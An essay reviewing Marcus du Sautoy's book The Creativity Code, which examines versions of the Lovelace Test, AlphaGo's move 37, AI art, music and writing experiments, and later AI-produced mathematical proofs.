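# Marcus du Sautoy's The Creativity Code (2019): its argument and reception

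## What does the book ask, and how could a machine pass its test?

*The Creativity Code* (2019) is a popular science book by the British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy about whether machines can be creative. Du Sautoy is a professor at Oxford, where he also holds the Simonyi chair for the Public Understanding of Science, and he uses number theory to classify symmetries. Fourth Estate published the book in Britain in early 2019 with the subtitle *How AI Is Learning to Write, Paint and Think*. The Belknap Press of Harvard University Press published the American edition in April with the subtitle *Art and Innovation in the Age of AI*. Du Sautoy concludes that AI is so far a partner for human creators, and that a machine will create in its own right only once it is conscious.

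The book has sixteen chapters. The first two discuss the meaning of creativity, the third covers the board game Go, and the next three explain algorithms and how they learn. Du Sautoy then gives two chapters to painting, two to mathematics, two to music, another to mathematics, two to language and storytelling, and the last to why people create at all.

Du Sautoy had a personal reason to write the book. In the opening chapter he admits to "a very existential crisis" over whether mathematicians will still have jobs in the coming decades, since numbers and logic seem to be what computers do best. His defence had always been that mathematics is creative, because a theorem can be true and still not be worth anyone's time. That defence works only if machines cannot create. He told the podcaster Joanna Penn that he had also used Go as a "protective shield", because playing it seemed to him close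 to doing mathematics. But in March 2016 a program beat one of the world's best Go players.

Du Sautoy calls whatever produces human art and ideas the "human code". He argues that creative work comes from neurons and chemistry that evolution has honed over millions of years, and that anyone who looks closely at the work starts to find rules in it. If so, a program might follow the same rules. This shows at most that machine creativity is possible in principle, since nobody knows how to write most of those rules down. Machine learning matters to him because it doesn't require anyone to write them down. In older, "top-down" programming, a person wrote every instruction, and the output seldom surprised the programmer. In "bottom-up" programming, a person writes a procedure by which the program adjusts itself to data or experience, and the coders often do not understand the result.

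Du Sautoy takes his definition of creativity from Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist whose ideas he encountered while serving on a Royal Society committee on machine learning. She defines creative work as new, surprising and valuable. Novelty is easy to achieve, since du Sautoy could set his computer to produce new symmetrical objects for ever. The symmetrical object he is proudest of surprised other mathematicians because it had an unexpected link to number theory, and it was valuable because the link suggested a new approach to an area full of unsolved problems. Value is the hardest criterion to pin down. Du Sautoy draws on Kant's phrase "exemplary originality", meaning an original act that inspires others, so a work's value can be judged only over time and by its audience.

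Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity, and du Sautoy illustrates each from art and mathematics. Exploratory creativity pushes an existing set of rules to its limits. Bach did this with Baroque tonality, and mathematicians did it over 150 years as they worked from four axioms to a full list of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Combinational creativity joins ideas from separate fields. Philip Glass drew on his work with Ravi Shankar for his minimalist music, and Grigori Perelman used tools for describing flow over surfaces to prove the Poincaré conjecture, which is about the possible shapes of the universe. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as Picasso did with cubism and as sixteenth-century mathematicians did when they allowed minus one to have a square root.

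Boden puts exploration at 97 per cent of human creativity. Du Sautoy does not explain how the figure was reached, but it matters to his argument because he thinks exploration is also what computers do best. He is fairly hopeful about combination too. An algorithm that crossed the blues with Boulez might open up a new sound world, or might produce a "dismal cacophony". Transformation is harder, because it is difficult to see how a program would arrive at the square root of minus one if all its data counted against such a number. Du Sautoy suggests dropping a constraint and seeing what emerges, and in this chapter, titled *Three Types of Creativity* in the American edition, he adds that a programmer can write an instruction to change course. But someone or something still has to choose which constraint is worth dropping.

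### The Lovelace Test and its predecessors

Du Sautoy's test draws on an objection that Ada Lovelace raised in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She warned that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything. Any creativity would belong to the person giving the orders. The engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", as the computer scientist Mark Riedl (2014) quotes her in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*. Du Sautoy's version of the sentence leaves out "know how to", though much of the objection depends on those words. The engineers of a learning program know how to order it to learn, but they may not know how to order the particular thing it ends up doing.

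Du Sautoy's Lovelace Test has these conditions:

1. An algorithm originates a creative work of art, which he glosses as something new, surprising and of value.
2. The process is repeatable, so a hardware error does not count.
3. The programmer cannot explain how the algorithm produced its output.
4. For the machine to be "truly creative", its contribution must also be more than an expression of the creativity of the coder or of whoever built the data set.

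He presents this as "a new test", but the name and the middle two conditions date from 2001. That year, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a replacement for the Turing Test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. A machine passes the Turing Test if a human judge mistakes it for a person in conversation, and they thought this format encouraged trickery. In their version, a machine passes if it produces some output by a process it can repeat and its designer cannot explain how. The process must be repeatable to rule out flukes, as in an example the blogger tra38 quotes in *The Lovelace Test Responds*. A factory robot bolts a spare tyre to a car's bumper by mistake, and nobody would credit it with the idea even if designers took the result for the start of a new kind of vehicle.

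Selmer Bringsjord did not expect machines to pass. He told Vice that engineers "know exactly what to expect" from their systems. For him, the possibility that no machine will ever pass is part of the test's point, because he suspects that real intelligence involves free will. Riedl reports that critics call the 2001 test unbeatable, because anyone with the resources to build a system could, given enough time, also explain what it did. This includes learning systems, since one can work out what data would have led to the output.

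Riedl therefore drops the explanation condition. In Lovelace 2.0, a human evaluator names a type of artefact and a set of constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is a valid story and meets the constraints. The result need not be beautiful, and a referee rejects demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each evaluator adds one constraint per round until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes. The test lets people compare systems, but it sets no score above which a machine counts as creative.

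| | Bringsjord and colleagues | Riedl | Du Sautoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Anything | An artefact that meets an evaluator's constraints | A creative work of art |
| Required quality | None stated | Amateur level | New, surprising and valuable |
| Can the designer explain it? | Must not be able to | Irrelevant | Must not be able to |
| Credit | No separate condition | No separate condition | Must go beyond coder and data set |

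The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) calls the original 2001 test "rather abstract" and notes how much human labour Riedl's version needs. Du Sautoy's version has a different difficulty, because he keeps the condition that made the original so hard to pass but wants a test that a machine might pass. He thinks a machine has nearly passed it.

### Move 37

The machine is AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Du Sautoy bases his case on one move in the second game.

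AlphaGo first learned Go from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five months before. The team trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the expert's next move 57 per cent of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted towards the moves that won. Finally, the team trained a "value network" on 30 million new self-play positions to predict the winner from the state of the board. Only a later version learned without human games, and this is the version that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, describes as learning "from scratch" in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*.

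AlphaGo looks ahead during a game by simulating continuations. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, combining the value network's estimate with the results of fast play-outs to the end of the game. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the human-trained network gives the move and N is the number of visits the move has already had. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move. Fan Hui reports that AlphaGo's calculations gave a one in ten thousand chance of a human player choosing move 37. At the same number of visits, a move with a one in ten chance would get a bonus a thousand times as large, so move 37 needed a high Q to become the most visited move.

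The move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* repeats a Go saying that the third line brings territory and the fourth brings influence. A shoulder hit on the fifth line invites the opponent to build along the fourth, which looked far too generous so early in a game. The commentator Michael Redmond thought the move was a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, and pointed to a more normal move elsewhere. A day later he still did not "really understand the mechanics of it", according to a Manning textbook. Lee thought for 12 minutes before replying.

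AlphaGo's shoulder hit easily meets the tests of novelty and surprise. The evidence for its value is that AlphaGo won the game and that, as Kierulf (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, the move made sense of two odd earlier moves and ended up with ten points of territory. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes Lee as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." But a Go move is not a work of art, as du Sautoy admits. He told James Taylor, in a podcast episode also titled *The Creativity Code*, that the move "kind of passes" the test.

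Whether move 37 was repeatable depends on whether the move itself or the process behind it has to repeat. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, examined the published design and concluded that the move could easily not have happened. A newly trained AlphaGo might never have met such moves in self-play. Even the same trained program samples moves at random during its search and might have missed this one. But the condition applies to the process, and the move did not result from a hardware fault. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) shows that KataGo, a later Go program, would play the same move after making one other exchange.

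On who deserves credit for move 37, du Sautoy argues in Goethe-Institut's *The Machine that Unleashes Our Creativity* that a human player who saw the line of code behind the move would have deleted it. But no such line existed, because the move came from millions of numerical weights and a search. Bailey argues more convincingly that, since the fast play-outs used a policy learned from human positions, the move's high value must have come mainly from the value network, and hence from self-play. If that is right, the program played move 37 because of what it learned from its own games, despite human data that counted against the move. DeepMind's engineers influenced the move only indirectly, by choosing the goal and the method of learning.

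### What does an explanation take away?

The weakest part of the test is the condition that the programmer cannot explain the output. Whether move 37 meets it depends on the kind of explanation one wants. For a move in an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues printed the value estimates, the human-move probabilities, each candidate move's share of the simulations and the line of play the program expected. That is an explanation of sorts, and Bailey could sketch one for move 37 from the published paper alone. Neither explains, in terms a Go player could learn from, why the value network rated such a position highly. AlphaGo fails the condition on the strict reading that Riedl reports but passes on a looser one, though perhaps only until somebody studies the network more closely.

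It is also odd for a machine's creativity to depend on what its programmer knows. Two identical programs could play the same move, and only the one whose engineer could not explain it would count as creative. Du Sautoy does not apply this standard to people. Gauss said he could not name the thread that led him to one of his discoveries, and du Sautoy comments that there was a thread of logic all the same. Coleridge claimed that *Kubla Khan* came to him whole in a vision. The surviving drafts show otherwise, but they do not make the poem less creative. It is hard to see why an explanation of AlphaGo's play should make it less creative.

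Taken literally, the condition means that a machine would stop counting as creative once better tools could explain its network. Yet one of du Sautoy's hopes is that computer art will show people how opaque programs reach their decisions, and any program it explained would then fail his test.

The condition sensibly aims to rule out programs whose programmers planted the result. But that depends on what the programmers put in beforehand, and a good explanation afterwards is the best way to find out. Without Bailey's reconstruction, there would be little reason beyond general astonishment to credit move 37 to self-play rather than to the human games or the engineers. Checking du Sautoy's last condition, that the machine must add something of its own, requires the kind of explanation that his third condition forbids. If one of the two has to be dropped, it should be the third.

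## What did AI painting, music and writing show him?

When du Sautoy began the book, he expected AI to be a decent writer, a good composer and a poor painter. Text and music come in sequences, so a program only has to choose the next word or note, and there was plenty of both to learn from. Vision had long been one of the hardest problems in AI. Du Sautoy (2020), in *AI Creativity and the Challenge of Time*, admits that he had this backwards. The painting programs impressed him, while the music and writing programs produced good fragments but their output then became incoherent. He was still hopeful that AI can be a creative partner, and that its art can show people both patterns in their own work and how a program works.

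### Painting

For The Next Rembrandt, a Dutch team working with Microsoft trained software on some 300 of Rembrandt's portraits to reproduce his lighting and his sitters' clothes and faces. The team also analysed the height of Rembrandt's paint and 3D-printed the new portrait in relief. When du Sautoy shows it next to a real Rembrandt, audiences often split over which is real. In a public lecture at the University of Oxford (2019), he recalled a Rembrandt expert whose only specific complaint was that the brushwork was 20 years too early for the style of the portrait. The art critic Jonathan Jones called the project a "horrible, tasteless, insensitive and soulless travesty". Du Sautoy makes fun of Jones but half agrees with him, since the world already has wonderful Rembrandts. A portrait designed to look like the others does badly on novelty and surprise, however good the likeness.

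In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait that an algorithm had produced. The price was $432,000, according to Silicon Reckoner, a mathematician's newsletter that reviewed the book at length. That price shows that someone would pay for a novelty, but it is weak evidence of the picture's quality. The French collective Obvious had made the portrait with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images from random numbers, and the discriminator classifies images as generated or as real paintings. The generator is never shown a painting and learns only from whether the discriminator mistakes its images for real ones. Ideally, it improves until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference.

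Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *CAN* that this kind of training doesn't push a generator to make anything new, because perfect copies of existing art would fool the discriminator. Their "creative adversarial network" adds a second signal. They trained the discriminator on about 75,000 paintings in 25 styles, from the early Renaissance to pop art. The generator then gets feedback on whether an image looks like art and on how confidently the discriminator can assign it to a style. The style penalty is lowest when the discriminator gives every style the same probability, 1/25, and grows without limit as the probability of any one style approaches 1. So the generator has to make images that pass for art but belong to no known movement. The team took the idea from the psychologist Colin Martindale, who thought that artists have to keep adding novelty because audiences get used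 to what they have seen, but can add only a little at a time without putting them off.

The team then showed images to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked whether an artist or a computer had made each one. In the first experiment this question came first, and in the second it followed five others, such as how novel or surprising the image was. The table gives the share of answers that credited an artist.

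| Images | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% | 85% |
| Creative adversarial network | 53% | 75% |
| Paintings from Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% |
| Ordinary GAN (sharper images in the second experiment) | 35% | 65% |

The raters took the network's images for human work more often than they did paintings from Art Basel, a leading contemporary art fair. In a third experiment, 21 people rated the network's images as more intentional, more communicative and more inspiring than either set of human paintings, which the team had not expected. But the researchers had left out Art Basel paintings with clear figures or obvious brushstrokes, because these would have revealed that a person made them. In the second experiment, the ordinary GAN, which was not trained to depart from known styles, also scored higher than the Art Basel paintings. Elgammal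 and colleagues concede that a program that copied human art perfectly would have scored higher than their network. The first two experiments test whether an image passes for human work, not whether it is creative.

Du Sautoy makes the study sound stronger than it was. In the University of Oxford lecture he said that people saw the computer's images at Art Basel without knowing that AI was involved. But only the human paintings came from the fair, and most of the raters had to say whether an artist or a computer had made each image. He also told Penn that the Christie's portrait came from a system that rejects derivative work, but that describes Elgammal's network, not the one Obvious used. Both systems attract him because they pair a maker with a critic. He quotes the poet Paul Valéry, "It takes two to invent anything", and he does mathematics this way himself. He suggests mad ideas to a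 colleague in Germany, who rejects them, and with a colleague in Israel the roles are reversed.

He later trained Elgammal's software on a series by the Mexican artist Eduardo Terrazas, who had spent decades reworking a single diagram. The program learned the diagram and varied it in a way du Sautoy thought was distinctive. After trying other data sets, though, he noticed that the software's pictures shared a style, which viewers who had seen a lot of AI art could recognize.

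### Music

David Cope's program Emmy (Experiments in Musical Intelligence) had been imitating Bach and other composers since the 1980s. François Pachet notes in *Playing with virtual musicians* (2002) that Cope did not produce the pieces entirely automatically. Du Sautoy makes his largest claim about Pachet's own program, the Continuator, which he built at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris. When a jazz musician plays a phrase on a keyboard and pauses, the program continues in the same style.

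It uses a Markov chain, which in its simplest form chooses the next note by looking only at the current one. Suppose the musician plays C D E C D G. Both times C occurs, D comes next. D also occurs twice, with E after it once and G after it once. The program therefore learns these rules:

- After C, play D.
- After D, play E or G, each with probability 1/2.
- After E, play C.
- After G, stop, because the musician did.

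Starting on C, the program plays C D and in effect tosses a coin. If the coin gives G, the phrase ends as C D G. If it gives E, the program goes back through C and D and tosses again. C D G has probability 1/2, the original phrase has probability 1/4, and C D E C D E C D G has probability 1/8. The program goes round the loop *n* times before it finishes with probability (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹. The musician never played the three-note phrase on its own, or the nine-note phrase at all, but would recognise both, because every step from one note to the next comes from the musician's own playing. The program has no plan. It tosses the same coin at every D, however many times it has gone round the loop, so it cannot build towards an ending or stop because a phrase has gone on long enough.

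Giving a Markov chain a longer memory can make it copy its source. If the program looked at the last three notes and started with C D E, it could only repeat the original phrase, since each group of three notes has just one continuation. In *Assisted music creation with Flow Machines*, Pachet, Roy and Carré (2020) report that longer memories also led to music that copied large chunks of the training material. A plain Markov chain also cannot follow even a simple rule such as "end on the note you began with", so they imposed such rules from outside in their Flow Machines project. For the *Boulez Blues*, they had the computer find the most probable blues in the style of Charlie Parker in which all 24 chords are different. Du Sautoy uses this cross between Parker and Boulez as an example of combinational creativity, but people chose the two ingredients and the rule that joined them.

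The real Continuator is more sophisticated than the six-note example. It looks for the longest run of recent notes that matches earlier input. If it finds no exact match, it tries a coarser description, such as the region of the keyboard instead of the exact pitch. It also had to be fast. Pachet measured about 60 milliseconds between notes in the guitarist John McLaughlin's fastest playing, and the program could learn a phrase and continue it in under five milliseconds.

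The jazz pianist Bernard Lubat told Pachet, "It is years ahead of me, yet everything it plays is unquestionably me." To du Sautoy, as Silicon Reckoner quotes him, this seemed "like the moment when the Lovelace Test got passed". That is hard to accept, because the test rules out anything the programmer can explain, and few learning programs are easier to explain than a Markov chain. Every probability comes from a count, and Pachet could in principle trace each continuation to the phrases the program learned it from. The next note is unpredictable only because it is drawn at random. The test also requires the machine to add something beyond its data set, but Lubat recognised the style as his own. AlphaGo has a much better claim to have passed the test. Some of what impressed Lubat may have been speed, since he also told Pachet that the program played long melodic phrases at close to the fastest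 tempo a human could manage.

Du Sautoy told the South African magazine Acumen that when Lubat and the program played behind a screen, the audience could never tell them apart. *All of the Rules of Jazz*, a music-theory article, notes that the program's makers tout it as having passed the Turing Test. Pachet's 2002 article describes enthusiastic musicians and astonished audiences but gives no scores from a blind test.

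Du Sautoy ran a more careful trial with Bach. The composer Robert Laidlow cut passages out of one of the English Suites, and a network trained on Bach's keyboard music filled the gaps, with no human editing. At the Oxford lecture, the audience held up cards to show whether they thought they were hearing Bach or the machine, and they took a long time to notice that the opening was not Bach. The pianist could tell because the machine's passages were so awkward to finger. Mahan Esfahani, who played a version at the Barbican in London, told du Sautoy that Bach had tried to catch the cadences of spoken English in these suites, which the network had not been trained on. Still, the machine had an easier task than composing a whole piece, because Bach had already supplied the overall shape. Du Sautoy writes that the Continuator, left to itself, is boring after five minutes.

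Programs such as Suno and Udio now generate whole songs. In November 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer, and played them two AI songs and one real one. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that 97 per cent could not tell the difference. If success meant labelling all three songs correctly, random guessing would succeed one time in eight, so 3 per cent is worse than chance. Perhaps listeners were mistaken about what AI music sounds like, or perhaps the scoring counted "don't know" as a failure. Either way, the result goes well beyond a duet with Lubat, although most pop songs are shorter than du Sautoy's five minutes.

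### Writing

Du Sautoy told Penn that, of the arts he looked at, writing was the one where AI was furthest from human standards. Botnik Studios, a group of coders and artists, had used the seven Harry Potter novels to produce the start of an eighth, *Harry Potter and the Portrait of What Looked Like a Large Pile of Ash*. It contains a good phrase, "leathery sheets of rain", but soon afterwards Ron begins to eat Hermione's family. When du Sautoy tried the software on his own books, it offered him 18 possible next words at each point, and he had to pick one. Ten such choices allow about 3.6 trillion different sequences (18¹⁰), so the person choosing deserves much of the credit. Du Sautoy took this as a warning about news stories, which tend to leave the human out because "AI has written a Harry Potter" makes a better headline.

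Short poems did better, partly because readers of poetry expect to supply some of the meaning themselves. Readers are also bad at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a poem. The Oxford audience voted heavily that a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins was written by a machine.

Du Sautoy also tested his readers. He gave keywords to a program that writes short essays and put the resulting 350 words in the book. Afterwards he admits this and asks, "Did you notice?" He told Goethe-Institut that the passage was slightly bizarre but fairly coherent, and that he was disappointed to find he could easily identify its sources. His editor did not know which passage it was. Years later he told Acumen that only one person had spotted it, which surprised him because it was "so badly written". This was a weak success, because readers had no reason to suspect a machine until he told them, and a passage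 with such obvious sources has little claim to be new.

In an April 2019 interview with The Verge, *An Oxford mathematician explains how AI could enhance human creativity*, du Sautoy said he had seen nothing that kept a coherent story going beyond three pages. He thought the programs lacked a sense of narrative arc. OpenAI had already announced its text generator GPT-2 that February, within weeks of the book going to print. GPT-2 also predicts what comes next, but it can take several hundred preceding words into account, while a typical Markov chain uses only a handful.

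Du Sautoy was still sceptical of AI writing in a later essay for the Swedish organisation Media Evolution. He calls the output of GPT-3 and ChatGPT remarkable, but says that the ideas generally fizzle out after a few pages and that a narrative of several chapters still seems too much for the models. Those models are now several generations old. Current ones can process a whole novel at once, so if their stories wander, short memory is no longer the reason.

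### The partner argument

Du Sautoy thinks that creative people easily get stuck repeating what has worked before, as he says he does in his own mathematics, and to that extent they behave like machines. A program trained on one person's work doesn't share that person's habits, so it can combine the same material in ways the person never tried. The person recognises the result as their own and starts to experiment again. Du Sautoy compares the jazz musician Bernard Lubat, who played with such a program, to a man sitting in the lit corner of a great hall until the program turns on the rest of the lights.

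The six-note example shows how this could happen. A chain that draws at random will eventually play every sequence its rules allow, including those the player always skips out of habit. The example also shows why the partnership needs a human, since a program with no plan can be a good partner but dull on its own. The musician György Kurtág Jr. told Pachet that the Continuator took over his repetitive tasks and left him free to organise the larger structure. Pachet at first tried to hide the program's controls, but found that deciding how long it should play, and in response to whom, took as much musical ability as improvising. He called this new role the "digital conductor".

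The evidence that such a partner makes people more creative is thin. It is mostly what a few musicians told Pachet, the program's inventor, who does not report whether Lubat played differently afterwards. In Pachet's early trials, children began to explore new ways of using the keyboard, which is suggestive, but he described these results as preliminary. Musicians have at least found the later tools useful. Benoît Carré, who co-wrote the Flow Machines paper, used them to make *Hello World*, which Pachet and colleagues call the first mainstream album composed with AI. Go may be the best example of a program making people more creative. Du Sautoy says players thought they had reached the summit of the game, and AlphaGo showed them they were in Snowdonia and there was an Everest to climb. By his account, they now play at a higher level because of what they learned from it.

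Much of the AI music on streaming services involves no such partnership. Wendel reports that by October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. They accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the fraud rate were still that high, genuine listening would come to less than half a per cent of all streams. This suggests that few people want fully AI-generated music. But Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce their share of streams. It also has a commercial interest in the subject because it licenses its detection tool to others.

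Listeners are not avoiding AI tracks on purpose either. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes a second Ipsos poll, in which 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Yet 57 per cent of the 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services that October brought at least one such track with them.

The same poll suggests that many people share du Sautoy's distinction between a partner and a replacement, but not his optimism. About 45 per cent would accept their favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54 per cent would object to a full track with little human involvement. Only 35 per cent thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, and 67 per cent thought it could lead to a loss of creativity, the opposite of what du Sautoy expects. These are opinions about what AI will do to music, and they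 may be wrong.

### The mirror argument

Du Sautoy also concludes that AI can find patterns in human art and taste that people have missed. He told The Verge about Netflix's recommendation algorithm, which grouped films using only what viewers liked and disliked. Some groups were plainly comedies. Others had no obvious theme, and du Sautoy suspects that these are genres people respond to but have never named. He may be right, but a group without a theme could also be an accident of who watched what. His other example is Jackson Pollock, whose drip paintings have the structure of a fractal, a shape that looks similar at different scales. That discovery came from mathematical analysis and did not need a program that could paint. Du Sautoy admitted at Oxford that he had not seen The Next Rembrandt reveal anything new about Rembrandt.

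The second part is that a program's art can show people how the program works. Du Sautoy's evidence is DeepDream, from Google. Engineers there took a network that had learned to recognise objects, gave it an image of random pixels, and repeatedly adjusted the image to strengthen whatever the network detected in it. The resulting picture shows what the network had learned to detect. When the engineers tried this with dumbbells, the pictures included arms, probably because few of the network's training images showed a dumbbell without a weightlifter. The pictures showed the engineers something about the program that they would not have learned from its code.

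But DeepDream is a special case, because the engineers made the pictures by working backwards from the network's responses, while most computer art doesn't show how the program works. Du Sautoy was intrigued by *The Seeker*, a computer-generated novel in which an algorithm reads the advice site wikiHow to find out what being human is like. He felt it took him inside the algorithm's head. However, the programmer, who goes by thricedotted, came up with the premise, so the novel may reveal more about a person's idea of an algorithm than about how the code runs.

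Du Sautoy warns that people who do not understand algorithms are at their mercy. He told Acumen that code has become too complex to examine line by line, so people need other ways to find out whether a program has learned badly or picked up biases, such as asking it to create something. The dumbbell example supports this for image recognition. But the engineers could see the mistake because they knew what a dumbbell looks like, and it is much harder to say what would count as a mistake in a tune or a story.

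## Why does he stop short of calling machines creative?

Du Sautoy calls AI a tool because, he argues, a machine does not choose what is worth making and has no inner life to express. The first reason comes from mathematics, his own subject.

### Choosing what to prove

In the book, du Sautoy wonders whether Demis Hassabis, whose algorithm reached the top rank in Go, could get an algorithm elected a Fellow of the Royal Society for proving a theorem. According to Silicon Reckoner, Hassabis whispers, "We're already on the case."

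The question depends on an analogy between Go and proof. Go has a few simple rules but far too many possible continuations to check, so good players rely on a feel for which moves look promising. A mathematician starts from axioms and known theorems and may take any logical step, but cannot check every route either. Du Sautoy told Penn that Go is closer to mathematics than chess is, because players are often not quite sure why they make a move.

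The analogy with Go works well once somebody has said what to prove, because a complete proof then counts as a win and software can check it. It fails for deciding what to prove. Jonnie Wolf writes in the Guardian that a won game of Go is valuable because the rules make it so, while most true theorems are worthless. A pocket calculator produces a new one whenever somebody adds two numbers that nobody has added before. AlphaGo could learn from playing itself because every game ended in a win or a loss, but mathematics has no such signal for whether a theorem was worth proving.

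Hassabis was referring to work on the Mizar Mathematical Library, one of the largest collections of formal proofs. Mizar is a proof assistant, which checks whether each step of a formally written proof follows. Du Sautoy credits a DeepMind and Google team with an "extra 3 percent" of theorems. *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (Loos, Irving and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Google Research and the University of Innsbruck, reports a matching figure.

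The team added a neural network to an existing theorem prover called E. To prove a statement, E assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction. At each step it takes one logical clause from a pile of unprocessed ones, works out what follows from it and the clauses already processed, and adds the results to the pile. The pile grows fast, so the choice of the next clause matters a great deal. The network, trained on more than 80,000 proofs found by automated provers, estimated how likely each clause was to be useful. E could take hundreds or thousands of steps in the time the network needed to evaluate one clause, so the team used the network for the first part of the search and E's faster rules of thumb for the rest.

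Automated provers had already proved 32,521 of the library's 57,882 theorems, or 56 per cent. With the network's help, the prover E proved 7.36 per cent of the rest, roughly 1,870 theorems, which raised the total to 59 per cent.

Du Sautoy was unimpressed. He compares this kind of program to "a mindless machine cranking out mathematical muzak", a line quoted in The Spectator Australia's *A computer will never write the Brandenburg Concertos* (2019). He also wonders whether any of the extra theorems would make him gasp. But people had already stated and proved all of those theorems in Mizar, and the program only found its own proofs. If the theorems are dull, the people who built the library are responsible. His point about choice still holds, though, because the program chose only which clause to process next.

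His other comparison is with Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every book that anyone could write. In his essay for Media Evolution, du Sautoy says that this library "contains everything and nothing", because nobody has made any choices. He contrasts it with the Bodleian Library in Oxford, whose books people have chosen to write and keep. (The Bodleian is entitled to a copy of everything published in Britain, so its librarians select less than he implies.) He argues that mathematical journals are like the Bodleian because they contain the theorems that mathematicians find exciting, out of an endless supply of true ones.

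Du Sautoy thinks mathematicians are like storytellers. Their characters are numbers and shapes, their narratives are proofs, and they decide which proofs are worth telling by how they react to them emotionally. He told Penn that he wants to take the people at his seminars on "a kind of emotional journey", so that they suddenly see a connection they had missed. A computer might produce a proof as complex as that of Fermat's Last Theorem and still leave everyone cold. He has kept to this view. Cunliffe met him at a rehearsal where actors were telling the story of the mathematician André Weil, and the headline of her article, *Marcus du Sautoy* (2024), quotes him as saying "A mathematician is a storyteller".

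The need for choice is a good reason to call the Mizar program a tool, but it seems unlikely to bar machines from creativity permanently. Du Sautoy more or less concedes this in the Media Evolution essay. He acquired his taste by reading the theorems and proofs that earlier generations valued. He compares this to how a program learns from data, and thinks an AI might learn taste in a similar way.

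### What happened when machines learned to prove things

In the same essay, written after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, du Sautoy said that AI was better at suggesting conjectures than at building proofs. His example was a 2021 project with DeepMind. His Oxford colleague Mark Lackenby believed there was an undiscovered relationship between two ways of describing knots, one geometric and one algebraic. A learning program searched through calculations of both and detected a pattern, which gave the mathematicians a new conjecture to work on. Du Sautoy compares the program to Galileo's telescope, which is apt because Lackenby had decided where to look.

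Du Sautoy thought proof was harder for AI because a proof needs a sustained line of thought. He called proof "the mathematician's novel" and thought AI's proofs meandered for the same reason as its stories and jazz. He expected AI to acquire the necessary intuition eventually.

For a few years this was a fair description. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) describes mathematicians using machine learning to find patterns, conjectures and counterexamples. As late as June 2026, Burtsev, He and colleagues argued in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that AI was augmenting human creativity in mathematics, not displacing it. The software they described could check proofs, search for counterexamples and propose intermediate steps.

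Much bigger results followed within months, and De Toffoli and Duede list the main ones in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI had already disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which set off a heated dispute over how much credit human mathematicians deserved. In October, the company released hundreds more results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

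Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It implies that the prime numbers, which look erratic, never stray too far from a predictable average pattern. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI system, Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, another proof assistant (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). By the next day, the organisations behind Lean had announced that the proof passed their checks. Other mathematicians ran it independently, using several checking programs in case one had a bug. They also confirmed that the code states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, because Lean can certify only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. Yates (2026) had pointed out this limit on the day of the announcement, in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

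Du Sautoy was right that AI would probably learn to prove difficult theorems, but he seems to have been wrong about what it would take. A person reading one line of Alpöge's file every second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. The argument holds together throughout, whether or not it resembles a story.

Kit Yates, a mathematician, thinks this may be mathematics' "Move 37 moment". He expects people to look back on it as the point when they realised that AI had overtaken humans at perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. The result is certainly valuable, because mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the proof removed that condition from all of them. But the comparison with move 37 is weaker in one respect. AlphaGo's move was a single stone that every Go player could see and begin to learn from the same day,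 whereas nobody can learn much by looking at 17 million lines of Lean.

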